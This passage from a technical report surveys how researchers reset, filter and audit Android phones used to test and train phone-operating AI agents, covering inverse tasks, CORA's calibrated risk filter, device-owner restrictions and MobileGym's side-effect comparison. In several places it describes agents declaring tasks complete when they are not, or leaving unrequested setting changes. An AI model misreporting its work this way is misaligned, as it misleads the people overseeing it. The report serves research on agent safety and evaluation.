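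The inverse tasks run after each round of the benchmark, not after each task, so changes can accumulate within a round. If an agent turns on senior mode, later Pinduoduo tasks in that round may start with it on. Human annotators recorded reference routes for all 1,080 tasks. These routes total about 7,000 steps, and most agents take more, so an accidental change early in a full round could affect thousands of steps.

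### How often the resets worked

UI-TARS-1.5, the agent with the best scores on the benchmark, carried out the 255 inverse tasks. Human reviewers found that 92% to 97% succeeded, depending on the part of the benchmark, which leaves about 14 failures per round.

The detailed instructions probably helped a lot. The same agent completed only 61% of the benchmark's basic tasks, which state a goal without explaining how to reach it. The two sets of tasks differ, so this is not a controlled comparison.

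An automatic checker also graded the resets and made mistakes. In the part of the benchmark that adds disruptions such as pop-ups, it passed 62 of 65 resets, while human reviewers passed 60, so the checker wrongly passed at least two. It checks which elements appeared on the screen and which ones the agent tapped, so it can pass a reset even when a tap did not have the intended effect.

Failed resets should not accumulate from round to round, because each inverse instruction describes the state the app should end in. If senior mode stays on after one round, the next reset can still turn it off, unless the instruction fails every time, perhaps because an app update has moved a button. When Wu and colleagues tested agents on newer versions of the apps two months after building the benchmark, scores shifted by up to 5%. The inverse instructions often describe where a button is and what it looks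 like, so updates could break them too.

Wu and colleagues do not compare scores with and without resets, so the benefit of resetting remains unmeasured. Leftover changes matter most when agents' scores are close. On the 310 basic tasks, UI-TARS-7B completed 145 and Mobile-Agent-V2 completed 144, so a single leftover setting could have reversed their order. UI-TARS-1.5 completed 189, and a few failed resets could not explain a lead that large.

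### Changes that no inverse covers

An inverse task undoes what the original task was meant to change. If an agent looking for Bilibili's message filter turns off notifications by mistake, the inverse task turns off the filter but doesn't turn notifications back on.

This weakness matters most when agents fail. GPT-4o failed about 70% of the basic tasks, and the benchmark allows agents up to three times as many steps as the reference route. After a failed attempt, the inverse may have nothing to undo because the intended change never happened, but anything the agent changed while searching for the right page remains.

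None of the published inverse tasks checks a global setting such as airplane mode. Agents start each task inside the relevant app, which keeps them away from Android's settings at first, but a swipe from the top of the screen can still open quick settings. Researchers connect to each phone through adb over a network, so they would notice if airplane mode cut that connection, but they could easily miss a per-app network restriction.

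The resetting agent can also cause new side effects. If it taps the switch next to the intended one, the phone ends up with two wrong settings instead of one. Wu and colleagues do not report what the failed resets did to the phones.

*Leave no Trace* (2017), a robotics paper, proposes training a second policy alongside the task policy to return a robot to its usual starting conditions. This is a stricter standard than an inverse task, which is written for one expected change, because the reset policy has to work from any state the robot may be in.

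A script can restore some of the settings that the inverse tasks miss. Cao and colleagues run one before each experimental cycle. They do not list what it restores, but it could include the adb commands for airplane mode and Wi-Fi. Such a script usually cannot change settings stored inside a commercial app, because that requires root access. A laboratory could therefore use a script for global settings and inverse tasks for settings within apps.

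### Leaving changes in place

*Darwin Mobile Agent* instead lets many changes remain. It trains agents by reinforcement learning on Android phones hosted by a cloud provider. Its developers chose cloud phones over laboratory phones partly because they can add more as needed, and over local emulators because they found the cloud phones more stable.

Fully resetting a cloud phone, for example by reinstalling its system image, takes several minutes. Darwin instead returns the phone to its home screen after each episode and fully resets it only periodically. Files, clipboard contents and settings can carry over from one episode to the next.

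The developers avoid a full reset after every episode, and a rough calculation shows why. If a reset takes five minutes and a step takes ten seconds, Darwin's longest episodes, at 32 steps, would last just over five minutes, so resetting after each one would nearly double the running time. With one accident per 1,000 steps, the formula in the previous section puts the best interval between resets at about 245 steps, or roughly eight of these episodes. Resets would then add about 12% to the running time, and accidents would spoil about 11% of the steps. The paper does not give the interval Darwin uses.

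The developers say they reset the phones periodically because leftover changes could make a limited set of tasks trivial. For example, one training task is to turn on dark theme. Once an agent has done so, the next agent given that task on the same phone may find it already complete.

Darwin can also have the agent clean up after itself. A task may have a setup phase, in which the agent creates the conditions the task needs, and a teardown phase, in which it removes what it created. The developers compared this procedure with their standard resets on eight tasks, four of which had a teardown phase. Agents got better at setup and teardown as training went on, and their success on the main tasks was similar under both procedures.

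However, an agent must complete each phase before starting the next, so if it fails the main task, it never reaches teardown and its changes stay until the next full reset. Teardown also shares the main weakness of inverse tasks, since it covers only changes the developers expected. The experiment measured success in each phase but did not check whether the phone's other settings had changed.

### Does leftover state make agents robust?

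Darwin Mobile Agent describes leftover state as a feature. It argues that a perfectly clean phone is unrealistic, partly because no reset can undo external effects, and that training on phones with leftover changes should therefore produce agents that cope better with real ones. The paper does not test this by comparing an agent trained on clean phones with one trained on phones with leftover changes.

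*See, Think, Act* found that agents often tap a switch that is already in the requested position, so a phone with dark theme already on may give an agent useful practice in leaving a switch alone. But if the theme is nearly always on, the agent could learn to declare the task finished without checking, which is a good reason to keep the periodic resets.

Experiments with simulated robots give the idea limited support. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a gripper to move a mug to different places on a table, then tested it from random starting positions instead of the usual ones. Performance fell by 37.4% for the policy trained with frequent resets, but by 14.3% and 2% for two policies trained with very few. The rarely reset policies had encountered a wider range of positions during training.

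That result comes from a single task, and the same paper contains stronger evidence for frequent resets. When a robot arm had to insert a peg, frequent resets led to a perfect score of 1.0, while no method with rare resets scored above 0.02. Sharma and colleagues found that without resets, robots tended to drift away from the states that mattered for the task. For instance, the peg got stuck around the box it was supposed to go into.

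The robot experiments also suggest that leftover changes are likely to help when they make a task different but still possible, as a mug in an unusual place does. Dark theme does the same on a phone, but airplane mode makes some tasks impossible unless the agent turns it off. Two of Darwin's eight basic training tasks, searching Amazon for sunglasses and finding a place to stay in Berlin on Booking.com, clearly need a connection. Setting an alarm does not, so the average score might not reveal that a phone is offline, as with AndroidWorld.

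An agent might learn to recover by opening the settings and turning airplane mode off. It would have to recognise the problem, find the switch and still finish the task within 32 steps. If it succeeded, the reward would reinforce this behaviour. Such a recovery would best support Darwin's argument, but the paper reports no example of one.

### Blaming the wrong action

If the agent does not recover, training can penalize actions that were correct. Suppose an agent opens Amazon, types "sunglasses" and taps the search button while the phone is offline. It receives no reward, although the same actions would have worked with a connection.

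This does not necessarily teach the agent to do the opposite. Suppose one way of searching succeeds in 60% of online episodes and another in 30%. If one episode in ten is offline, their success rates fall to 54% and 27%, so the better method still gets more reward on average. The main problem is a weaker and noisier signal. The noise can still mislead training over a short period, because one offline phone among the eight in Darwin's basic setup could supply about an eighth of the data until its next full reset.

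Training may not penalize the action that caused the fault. Darwin rewards each episode separately, so an agent that turns on airplane mode just after completing its task can still receive the full reward. The resulting failures occur in later episodes, and training attributes them to the agent's actions in those episodes.

*Darwin Mobile Agent* reports two results relevant to device failures, though neither involves an agent changing a setting. A major network outage interrupted one training run on 32 phones, and learning resumed normally once the connection returned. This shows that the training system can recover from an outage, but not that the agent learned to handle one.

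The developers also compared two ways of handling episodes cut short by a crash or similar fault. One used the training system's estimate of the reward still to come, and the other assumed that this reward was zero. Assuming zero led to faster learning and higher final success, even though it can penalize sound actions taken before a crash. Wrongly penalizing some actions is therefore tolerable when the alternative is an unreliable estimate. The developers did not test discarding the affected episodes.

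*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which trains agents that act by writing code, does discard episodes spoiled by infrastructure faults, including corrupted state that carries over from one episode to another. Its reward is either success or failure, so a server crash would otherwise look the same as a mistake by the agent. If the agent itself causes a failure, for example by writing an endless loop, the episode stays in the data as a failure.

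Applied to phones, this rule would keep the episode in which the agent turned on airplane mode in the data, and the controller would drop the offline episodes that followed. The controller would have to read the setting through adb before and after every episode. To discourage the tap itself, the developers would also need to add a penalty for it, because the agent may have completed its task anyway.

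The system in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* looks for such faults after each run, when a model reviews the whole run and decides whether the task succeeded, the agent failed or the environment failed. The system stops using an unhealthy phone until someone has inspected it, which could keep an offline phone from spoiling many more runs. But if an agent caused the outage, the label "environment failure" could hide that, as it could in *Same Tasks, Different Apps*.

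That system also lets several agents use different apps on the same phone at once, each on its own virtual screen. This increases the training data collected per hour across the whole cluster about twentyfold. Because the agents share a phone, one that turned on airplane mode could disconnect all the others, and the recordings of the disconnected agents would contain no action that explained the failure.

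## Blocking actions before they run: BlueLM-GUI, CORA and Android device policy

Resetting a physical phone can take minutes and sometimes fails, so preventing a change is often easier than undoing it. An action filter is a rule or model that inspects each proposed action before the phone carries it out, and can block it or ask a person whether to proceed. Unlike VET, a filter can stop the first accident, but it catches only the kinds of action its developers anticipated. The filters in BlueLM-GUI, GraceBench and CORA mainly target payments, private data and other high-stakes actions, so they may miss a tap on the airplane mode icon, which looks harmless by comparison.

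### An audit on hundreds of phones

The phone maker vivo trained BlueLM-GUI, a model that operates phones, by reinforcement learning on hundreds of physical phones and some emulators. The phones have current apps, live network connections and signed-in accounts. According to the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*, free exploration on such phones is risky, so a safety audit checks every action and blocks any that involve private data, money or prohibited content. vivo uses the same audit in its released product.

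Airplane mode, Wi-Fi and the system language fit none of those categories. Turning on airplane mode spends no money and reveals no private data, so the audit as described would let it through. The developers report no error rates for the audit, so it is unclear how many harmful actions it misses or how many harmless ones it blocks.

After the run, three evaluators do a second check, using a safety checklist that also covers sensitive permissions and irreversible dangerous operations. If any of them finds a violation, the run counts as a failure. This stops a dangerous run from serving as a good example in training, but it does not protect the phone, because the action has already happened. Airplane mode would probably pass this check too, because it is easy to reverse.

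The training reward could discourage the tap. A language model rates every action in a run as necessary (+1), harmless but useless (0) or pushing the task off course (−1). If an agent turned on airplane mode and the app then stopped loading, the tap could earn −1. But the language model would have to connect the tap with errors that might appear several steps later, and the developers do not test whether it can.

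An accidental settings change that gets past these checks could also affect the next task. During automatic data collection, the controller stops background processes and clears the target app's data through adb before each task, but neither step turns airplane mode off. When a run fails because of a network fault, the system tries to repair the phone's environment and collects the run again, but the developers do not list what this repair restores.

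### A known path through the settings

vivo has a separate way of collecting data from system settings and other deep menus, where small differences in layout or wording can make blind exploration fail. The prompt gives the model the full path, such as Settings → WLAN → Advanced Settings → MAC Address, and the model follows it. If the model reaches an irreversible switch or a system confirmation dialog, it asks the user and continues only after confirmation. In another version, the prompt gives a search term and tells the model which result to open.

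A known path reduces accidents because the model opens fewer pages and doesn't need to try unfamiliar switches. As the manufacturer, vivo already knows where its settings are and how they differ between phone models and system versions. Other teams would have to write the paths by hand or find them by exploring.

The confirmation rule covers irreversible switches, so it would not apply to airplane mode unless the phone showed a dialog. The developers do not explain who answers confirmation requests when phones run unattended, or how often the model fails to issue them.

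The closest measurement is vivo's own 150-task benchmark, MobileGUI-VBench. In nearly 40% of the tasks, the model should stop at some point and consult the user. A model that continues past a decision about money or private data without handing over control fails the task, even if it reaches the goal. BlueLM-GUI scored 87.4%, and the best closed-source model scored 82.3%. Another model, PhoneBuddy, scored 83.2% on AndroidWorld but only 39.0% on MobileGUI-VBench, which suggests that a model that is good at completing tasks won't necessarily stop when it should.

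The remaining 12.6% of BlueLM-GUI's tasks include ordinary task failures, so this figure is not a safety error rate. The benchmark uses only third-party apps apart from the photo gallery, so it provides no evidence about global settings.

### GraceBench: leaving settings until last

*How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents GraceBench, a benchmark that checks whether agents stay on course in ten mobile apps. The benchmark needs a map of each app's screens and the actions that connect them, so the researchers first had an agent explore the apps. The agent identified the current screen and proposed actions. A separate program, called the harness, checked each proposal, carried out the chosen action and recorded the result.

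The harness blocks these risky actions: payments, orders, top-ups, withdrawals, authentication, authorisation, sharing outside the app, publishing, and changes to an account's assets. It recognises them by words and by risk labels attached to the action. A risky button still appears on the map, marked as a boundary, but the harness does not press the final confirmation. It is explicitly allowed to submit searches and apply filters.

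No category covers global settings. What protects them is the order of exploration. Before starting, the researchers list each app's main functions, such as search, product pages and the cart in a shopping app. The agent explores low-value settings branches only after it has covered those functions. The harness ranks the waiting actions by

score = 10h + w + 18·[swipe] + 4·[up or left] − 100·[risky] − 80·[needs review] − 15·[recollect]

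where h counts the high-value concepts linked to the action, and w is 30, 20, 5 or −10, depending on its priority. Each term in square brackets is 1 if it applies and 0 if not. A normal-priority search button with one high-value concept scores 15, while a low-priority tap in the settings scores −10. The agent makes the final choice, so the ranking is only advice.

Leaving settings until late in a run limits the damage from an accident. Android's engineers limited damage in the same way when they moved the Monkey test to the end of the sequence. An agent that turns off the network at step 450 of a 500-step run spoils the remaining 50 steps, compared with 450 if it does so at step 50.

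The harness also keeps swipes within the scrollable part of the screen when it can identify that area, which makes them less likely to open quick settings. Zhang and colleagues report no error rate for the risk gate. The gate relies partly on words, so it could miss a switch that has only an icon.

The benchmark's results suggest how often such a gate would have to handle unnecessary actions. Across 3,718 runs by agents with assigned tasks, 51% of the successful runs contained a detour or a loop. Agents went off course in 7% to 51% of their steps on average, depending on the model and the instructions. Any of those steps could change a setting, and a success score would not show it.

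### CORA: a risk score with a calibrated threshold

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) scores the risk of each action instead of using a list of forbidden categories. A model called the Guardian takes the user's goal, the current screen, the recent history and the proposed action, and returns a risk score s between 0 and 1. If s is no higher than a threshold τ, the phone carries out the action. Otherwise another model, the Diagnostician, determines whether to abort, ask the user or have the agent reconsider.

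The Guardian scores the action as well as the screen because the same screen may show a harmless "Cancel" button beside "Confirm Transfer". Feng and colleagues trained it on 1,588 examples, about half of them harmful. The Guardian also keeps the user's original goal fixed so that a malicious pop-up cannot replace it.

A score of 0.3 does not necessarily mean a 30% chance of harm, so the developers need a way to choose the threshold. They use conformal risk control, a statistical method that sets the threshold from labelled examples. Let ℓ be 1 if an action is harmful and 0 if it is not. The loss is

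L(τ) = ℓ if s ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

so a harmful action counts only if the phone carries it out. Given n calibration cases and a limit α on the expected loss, the method chooses the largest τ for which

(H(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where H(τ) is the number of harmful calibration actions that would pass. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the next action is harmful and passes too. The method then guarantees that the expected loss on the next action is at most α.

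The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

### An example with 199 cases

With 199 calibration cases and a 5% limit, at most nine harmful actions may pass, because (9 + 1)/200 is exactly 5% and a tenth would raise it to 5.5%.

If the set contains 40 harmful actions, the threshold goes just below the tenth-lowest score among them. The new action brings the total to 200 cases. That action can cause harm only if it is harmful and scores below the threshold, which would put it among the ten lowest-scoring harmful actions of the 200. Under exchangeability, each of the 200 cases is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance of this is at most 10/200, or 5%.

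This argument holds even if the Guardian's scores are poor. Many harmful actions then get low scores, which lowers the threshold and makes the system block more harmless actions.

The 5% limit is a share of all proposed actions, including those the system blocks. Feng and colleagues also describe it as a limit on the actions the phone carries out, but the formula does not guarantee that. If only half of all proposals passed, harmful actions could make up 10% of those carried out.

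A per-step limit also permits more harm in longer runs. With a 5% limit, a run of 500 steps could include 25 harmful actions on average, so exploration needs a much lower limit than a short task does.

The limit may have no effect on rare accidents. If an agent turns on airplane mode once in 1,000 steps, as in the earlier examples, it meets a 5% limit without any filter. A set of 199 cases would have an 82% chance of containing no such accident. If the set has fewer than ten harmful cases of any kind, the method can set the threshold so high that every action passes.

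Lowering the limit α requires many more labelled cases. Even if no harmful calibration action passes, 1/(n + 1) must not exceed α, where n is the number of calibration cases. A limit of one accident in 10,000 steps therefore needs at least 9,999 cases.

Limiting the share of accidents that pass the filter would take fewer examples. A developer could calibrate the filter on 199 recorded accidents alone and set the threshold so that at most nine pass. If future accidents resembled these, the filter would miss at most 5% of them on average, reducing a rate of one accident per 1,000 steps to one per 20,000. Feng and colleagues do not test this variant, and collecting 199 varied accidents would take work.

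### How CORA performed

On a held-out set of 1,075 actions with a 5% limit, calibration produced a threshold of 0.952. At this threshold, 89.95% of the actions passed, and harmful actions that passed made up 2.42% of the total. A fixed threshold of 0.5 reduced that harm to 0.56% but let only 85.77% of actions through. Calibration allows more harm here because it selects the highest threshold within the limit.

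Another experiment exceeded the limit. Feng and colleagues kept the Guardian and compared the Diagnostician with simpler rules. At the same threshold of 0.952, executed harmful actions made up 5.67% of all actions with the Diagnostician and 8.84% with the rules. The two versions differ only in how they handle actions the Guardian has rejected, so these figures appear to include rejected actions that the later stage released. The mathematical guarantee covers the Guardian's threshold but not those later decisions.

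The main test used Phone-Harm, a benchmark with 150 harmful tasks and 150 benign ones. On the harmful tasks, harmful steps that the phone carried out made up 4.37% of all steps with CORA and 3.58% for the AutoGLM agent without it. However, the phone carried out 79.80% of all steps with CORA and 44.44% without it. Feng and colleagues call the share of steps carried out the "Goal Achievement Rate", although it does not measure whether the agent achieved its goal.

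Some of the published numbers conflict with their definitions. With a keyword filter, harmful actions that the phone carried out are reported as 24.37% of all steps but only 22.59% of the steps carried out. The second percentage cannot be lower, because both count the same actions and the steps carried out cannot outnumber all steps. Small differences between the methods therefore deserve little weight.

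CORA's false-alarm rate varies widely between benchmarks. On Phone-Harm's benign tasks, CORA called the Diagnostician in 0.42% of steps. On MobileRisk, another safety benchmark for phone agents, it flagged 53.92% of safe cases and caught 76.47% of unsafe ones. During exploration, a filter with the MobileRisk false-alarm rate would block much of what the agent was meant to discover.

CORA raises the average time per step only slightly, from 20.52 to 21.37 seconds, but steps that involve the Diagnostician take 34.13 seconds. On 20 harmless AndroidWorld tasks, AutoGLM completed eight with CORA and six without it. The difference is too small to show an improvement, but there is no sign that the filter made the agent less capable.

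### Why exploration strains the guarantee

The guarantee covers only actions labeled as harmful. Feng and colleagues include "silently altering settings" among the mistakes they want to prevent, but the prompt for their automatic judge normally allows opening settings pages. Its list of directly harmful actions includes payments, irreversible deletions and high-risk permissions, but not network switches. The judge allows an action when the evidence is insufficient, and it cannot use later screens, so the errors that follow an airplane-mode tap would not affect its decision.

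Exploration also removes much of the basis for judging an action. Feng and colleagues label an action harmful if it would violate the user's goal or advance an unsafe outcome. Turning off Wi-Fi is clearly unrelated to booking a restaurant, but it may seem appropriate when the goal is to find out what the phone can do.

An explorer seeks out screens it has not seen, so new cases are unlikely to resemble the calibration cases. The Guardian may give an unfamiliar switch a low score, and the calibration set may contain no similar switch to reveal the mistake. Reinforcement learning also changes the agent, so last week's actions may not represent today's.

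Each step in a run also affects later ones. After an agent turns on airplane mode, it may see a long series of error pages that are rare in the calibration data. Feng and colleagues keep related steps together when they divide their data, so that near-duplicates do not appear in both the calibration and test sets. This makes the evaluation fairer, but the steps in a new run are still not exchangeable with the calibration cases.

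Feng and colleagues also propose weighting each calibration case by its app's share of actual use divided by that app's share of the calibration set, kept within fixed limits. If a calendar app makes up 10% of the calibration cases and 30% of use, each calendar case gets a weight of 3. But if an explorer opens an app that is absent from the calibration set, there are no cases to reweight. They do not claim that weighting always restores the original guarantee.

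A developer could label a sample of actions from each new app and recalibrate the threshold before a long run. They would need to check it again after major changes to the agent or the app. Without these steps, the score can still help rank risky actions, but there is little evidence that the percentage limit holds.

### Restrictions that Android enforces

Android can block some settings changes even if a filter doesn't recognise the action as harmful. This requires a device owner, an app with administrative control over the whole phone. Android Developers describes fully managed phones as company-owned devices used only for work, so the method suits a laboratory better than a personal phone. The laboratory can write its own management app or use an existing service.

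Android Developers' *UserManager* lists the available restrictions. Four are especially relevant to exploring agents:

| Restriction | What it prevents | First Android version |
|---|---|---|
| `DISALLOW_AIRPLANE_MODE` | Using airplane mode anywhere on the device | 9 |
| `DISALLOW_CHANGE_WIFI_STATE` | Turning Wi-Fi on or off | 13 |
| `DISALLOW_CONFIG_LOCALE` | Changing the device language | 9 |
| `DISALLOW_APPS_CONTROL` | Clearing an app's data, disabling it or uninstalling it through the settings | 5 |

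Android Developers' *API Diff Specification* (2018) confirms that the airplane mode and language restrictions were both added in API level 28 (Android 9). Wang's *Turn off airplane mode when DISALLOW_AIRPLANE_MODE is set*, a change to Android's code, makes applying the airplane mode restriction turn airplane mode off if it is already on. The Wi-Fi restriction also stops airplane mode from changing the Wi-Fi state, according to Android source code published by the e Foundation.

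This kind of restriction applies to the setting rather than to a particular button, so one device policy covers every airplane mode switch on the phone.

`DISALLOW_APPS_CONTROL` does not apply to adb, so a controller can still clear an app's data between runs, but the agent cannot do so through the settings. Other restrictions block outgoing phone calls and text messages, but they would not stop an agent from posting a comment or sending a message through an internet app.

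No restriction on the list specifically covers per-app network access, so a laboratory would have to test whether an agent can still reach the switches that control it. `DISALLOW_DEBUGGING_FEATURES` prevents access to debugging features, which the controller needs for adb, so it is not a suitable way to protect USB debugging.

Lock task mode can close some of these gaps by keeping the agent out of the Settings app. Android Developers' *Lock task mode* explains that only apps on the device owner's list can run, so if Settings is not on the list, the agent cannot open it to turn off USB debugging or restrict an app's data.

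The mode also blanks the status bar, hides notifications and removes the Home and Overview buttons, according to Android Developers. This should keep quick settings closed, unlike Monkey's package limit. Testers should still try the swipe that opens quick settings on each phone model before a long run.

Lock task mode dates from Android 5, but Android 9 made it much more useful for testing other companies' apps. Before then, each app's developers had to add support for the mode. According to Android Developers, since Android 9 the device owner can launch any app on its list in lock task mode. The owner can also turn selected interface features back on, but a careless selection could reopen a route to the settings.

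The papers on BlueLM-GUI, GraceBench and CORA don't report using device-owner restrictions or lock task mode. Their filters run in the agent's own software and must recognise each dangerous action. For a known setting such as airplane mode, an Android restriction is simpler and more dependable. CORA's approach is more useful for actions that no device policy covers, such as a purchase inside an app.

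### What blocking costs

An explorer cannot record what a blocked control does. GraceBench's explorer can stop once it has covered an app's main functions, even if risky actions and low-value settings remain unexplored. The benchmark's ten maps contain 2,909 screens and 3,116 transitions, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these do not cover everything the apps can do.

Blocking can also lead an explorer to record something false. If the device owner has disabled airplane mode on the test phone, the explorer might record that the switch does nothing, which would be true in the laboratory but wrong on a user's phone. GraceBench's boundary marks are a better model because they record that a control exists and that the explorer did not test its effect.

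False alarms do more harm when a function takes many steps to reach. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions at random, an explorer has about a 90% chance of completing a ten-step path. If it blocks 10%, the chance falls to about 35%. Real filters are less random and may block the same button every time. Retrying would then not help, and everything reached through that button would stay unexplored.

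Asking a person preserves more coverage but takes time. CORA's Guardian rejected about 10% of actions in the held-out test, so at that rate a 500-step run would produce about 50 questions if a person had to decide each case. That may be acceptable when a team is carefully collecting a few examples, but it would defeat the purpose of unattended exploration on hundreds of phones.

Blocking is more useful when the device is hard to restore. In an emulator with reliable snapshots, an agent can try the airplane mode switch, record what happens and reload the earlier state. Blocking the switch there gives up useful knowledge to avoid a fault that is easy to repair. On a physical phone with signed-in accounts, turning on airplane mode by accident can spoil several runs, so a restriction makes more sense.

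Some settings pages exist only on a particular manufacturer's phones, so an emulator cannot show them all. A laboratory could explore those pages on a separate phone with test accounts, following known paths, as vivo does. It could lift one restriction at a time, restore the settings after each session and run these sessions last.

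## Detecting side effects from device state: MobileGym and OS-Sentinel

Action filters and device policies stop only the changes that someone anticipated. To find the accidental changes they miss, a controller can compare the device's state before and after the agent acts. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026; a different team from MobileBench-OL's) does this on a simulated phone whose state is all available as data. *OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses emulated Android phones, where it has to record the state itself and captures only part of it.

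### A phone made of structured data

MobileGym, released in May 2026, runs in a web browser. It looks and responds much like an Android phone, with notifications, a keyboard and a back button, but it doesn't run Android. Its 28 apps consist of 12 imitations of everyday apps, such as WeChat, Reddit and Spotify, and 16 system apps, including Settings. None of them connects to a real service, so an agent can send a message or make a payment without any external effect.

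The simulator keeps its state as JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. A large read-only layer holds public content, such as posts and products, and a much smaller layer on top holds everything the agent can change, from chat messages to device settings. Copying the smaller layer is enough to save the phone's state, restore it or compare it with an earlier one. The agent receives only screenshots, not the JSON.

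### Subtracting the expected changes

Each task comes with a list of the changes it should cause. When the episode ends, MobileGym compares the final state with the initial one and removes the changes on the list. Whatever remains is an "unexpected side effect". If Δ is the set of entries that changed and E the set of expected changes, the side effects are

U = Δ \ E

where the backslash means "without". The benchmark's measure is the share of episodes in which U is not empty.

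*Writing bench_env Task Judges*, MobileGym's guide for task writers, shows how precise the list can be. One kind of entry allows a change only to a certain contact's blocked status, so editing the contact's name counts as a side effect. Another allows exactly one new post, so posting twice fails. Any change outside the list fails the task, even if the agent reached the goal.

Suppose the task is to tell Mom on WeChat that the user will be late. The agent sends the message, then swipes down from the top of the screen, hits the airplane icon and declares the task complete. Someone who checked only the chat would pass this run. But the simulator has a connectivity manager, a component that keeps the radio settings consistent, and it responds to airplane mode by switching off Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile data as well. If all three were on at the start, the comparison looks like this:

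| Entry | Before | After | Expected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New messages to Mom | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Airplane mode | Off | On | No |
| Wi-Fi | On | Off | No |
| Bluetooth | On | Off | No |
| Mobile data | On | Off | No |

Five entries changed and the task expected only one, so the other four are side effects, all from a single tap. The measure counts the episode once, however many entries U contains. The task fails even though the message arrived, and the episode also counts as a false completion because the agent declared success.

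The accuracy of the result depends on the list of allowed changes. If the user had asked for airplane mode, the task's author would have to allow for the three radios too, or a correct run could fail. A list that is too broad lets real accidents through. Wu and colleagues try to catch both kinds of mistake with automated tests, which include runs with unintended side effects, and by having a person carry out every task by hand.

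Unlike VET, this method does not depend on exploration getting stuck, and unlike MobileExplorer's screen comparison, it works when the change doesn't appear on screen. But comparing only the starting and final states misses temporary changes. If an agent turned airplane mode on at step 3 and restored the original settings at step 15, the two states would match, even though the phone had been offline for 12 steps.

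MobileGym can also export the JSON state and screenshots from before and after every action. Comparing the states would reveal the temporary change and the tap that caused it. Wu and colleagues propose using these records to train models that predict how a phone will respond. An explorer could also use the records to avoid writing false notes. For example, if a search button produced an error, its record would show that the phone was already offline.

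### Side effects in nine agents

Wu and colleagues ran nine agents on 256 test tasks. They ran the open-source models four times each, Gemini 3.1 Pro twice, and the other two proprietary models once because of the cost. The simulator reset before every task.

| Agent | Runs of the test set | Tasks completed | Episodes with side effects | Average steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 58.8% | 5.5% | 16.4 |
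| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 1 | 52.0% | 4.7% | 17.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 1 | 45.7% | 14.5% | 20.6 |
| AutoGLM-Phone-9B | 4 | 20.0% | 12.6% | 26.8 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 4 | 15.4% | 7.7% | 21.6 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Think | 4 | 15.1% | 14.1% | 24.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 4 | 13.8% | 11.0% | 27.6 |
| Step-GUI-4B | 4 | 12.9% | 7.6% | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 4 | 9.4% | 10.0% | 17.6 |

Agents with high success rates can still cause many side effects. Qwen3.6-Plus completed almost half the tasks but had the most side effects. UI-Venus and GUI-Owl completed nearly the same share of tasks, yet GUI-Owl had side effects almost twice as often. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since each ran 1,024 episodes. The difference between Gemini and Doubao is too small to mean much, because Doubao's 4.7% side-effect rate represents only about 12 episodes.

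Episode length does not explain the ranking either, although longer episodes give an agent more opportunities for accidents. Step-GUI had the longest episodes and one of the lowest rates. It had roughly one affected episode per 400 steps, compared with roughly one per 140 for Qwen3.6-Plus.

Those rates are well above the one accident per 1,000 steps in this report's earlier examples, but they cover every kind of unexpected change, such as an extra message or an account followed by mistake. Wu and colleagues don't break the changes down by kind, so we don't know what share involved global settings. If a tenth did, the rate for global settings would be roughly one per 1,400 to 4,000 steps.

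The agents were also carrying out assigned tasks, most of which gave them no reason to open the settings. An agent exploring freely would try more unfamiliar controls and might cause more changes. The developer would also have no list of expected changes to subtract, because nobody knows beforehand what exploration should alter. The developer could allow any change inside the app under study and treat every change to a global setting as a side effect. MobileGym's lists seem flexible enough for this, though Wu and colleagues do not try it.

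### Penalizing side effects in training

MobileGym also uses the comparison in reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, the weakest of the nine, with GRPO, a method in which the model attempts a task several times and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. Each group had eight attempts, all starting from identical copies of the phone.

The reward starts as the share of the task's checks that the agent passed. It is multiplied by 0.8 if the agent reaches the goal but leaves an unexpected change, and by 0.8 again if the agent declares completion without full success. As the rules are written, the agent that messaged Mom and left airplane mode on would receive 0.64, while an agent that only sent the message would receive 1.

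This side-effect penalty is more direct than BlueLM-GUI's because no model has to infer from later screenshots that the tap did harm. However, the penalty applies only when the agent reaches the goal, so an agent that fails to send the message is not penalised further for leaving the phone offline. The penalty is also the same for a changed colour theme as for a deleted account.

Training raised the model's success rate on the test tasks from 9.4% to 22.2%. Wu and colleagues do not report the model's side-effect rate after training, so it is unclear whether the penalty worked.

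### Cheap enough to copy

A MobileGym phone uses about 400 MB of memory and starts in about 3 seconds. Wu and colleagues measured about 4.5 GB and 78 seconds for AndroidWorld's emulator. Their memory figure is higher than the 2 GB in AndroidWorld's documentation because it includes everything the emulator needs on the host. The 78 seconds probably overstates the usual delay, since they ran the emulator without KVM, a Linux feature that speeds up virtual machines. But AndroidWorld also has to set up its apps after the emulator boots, which can take another minute or more.

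One server ran 256 simulated phones at once, using about 100 GB of memory, and finished the test set in about six minutes. The same number of emulators, at 4.5 GB each, would need more than a terabyte.

Restoring a saved state takes milliseconds, far less time than loading an emulator snapshot. If a restore takes 10 milliseconds, a step takes 20 seconds and an accident happens once per 1,000 steps, the best interval between resets is one step by the earlier formula. An explorer could copy the phone, press an unfamiliar switch in the copy, check which entries changed and discard the copy. Wu and colleagues do not describe exploring this way.

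Wu and colleagues' account of AndroidWorld also supports the earlier inference that airplane mode can carry over between its tasks. They report that the reset command returns to the home screen and clears a record of recent interactions, but does not restart the emulator. AndroidWorld restores the state each task needs from copies of the apps' files. Neither step would turn airplane mode off.

### Missing settings

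Knowing the full state of a simulated phone is useful only as far as the simulation resembles a real one. MobileGym's Settings app defines 623 pages, but an agent can reach only 135, and 46 of those are placeholders with nothing to change. That leaves 89 pages with working controls, about one in seven of the total. The paper does not list these 89 pages, so a developer interested in per-app network restrictions would first have to check whether the simulator includes them.

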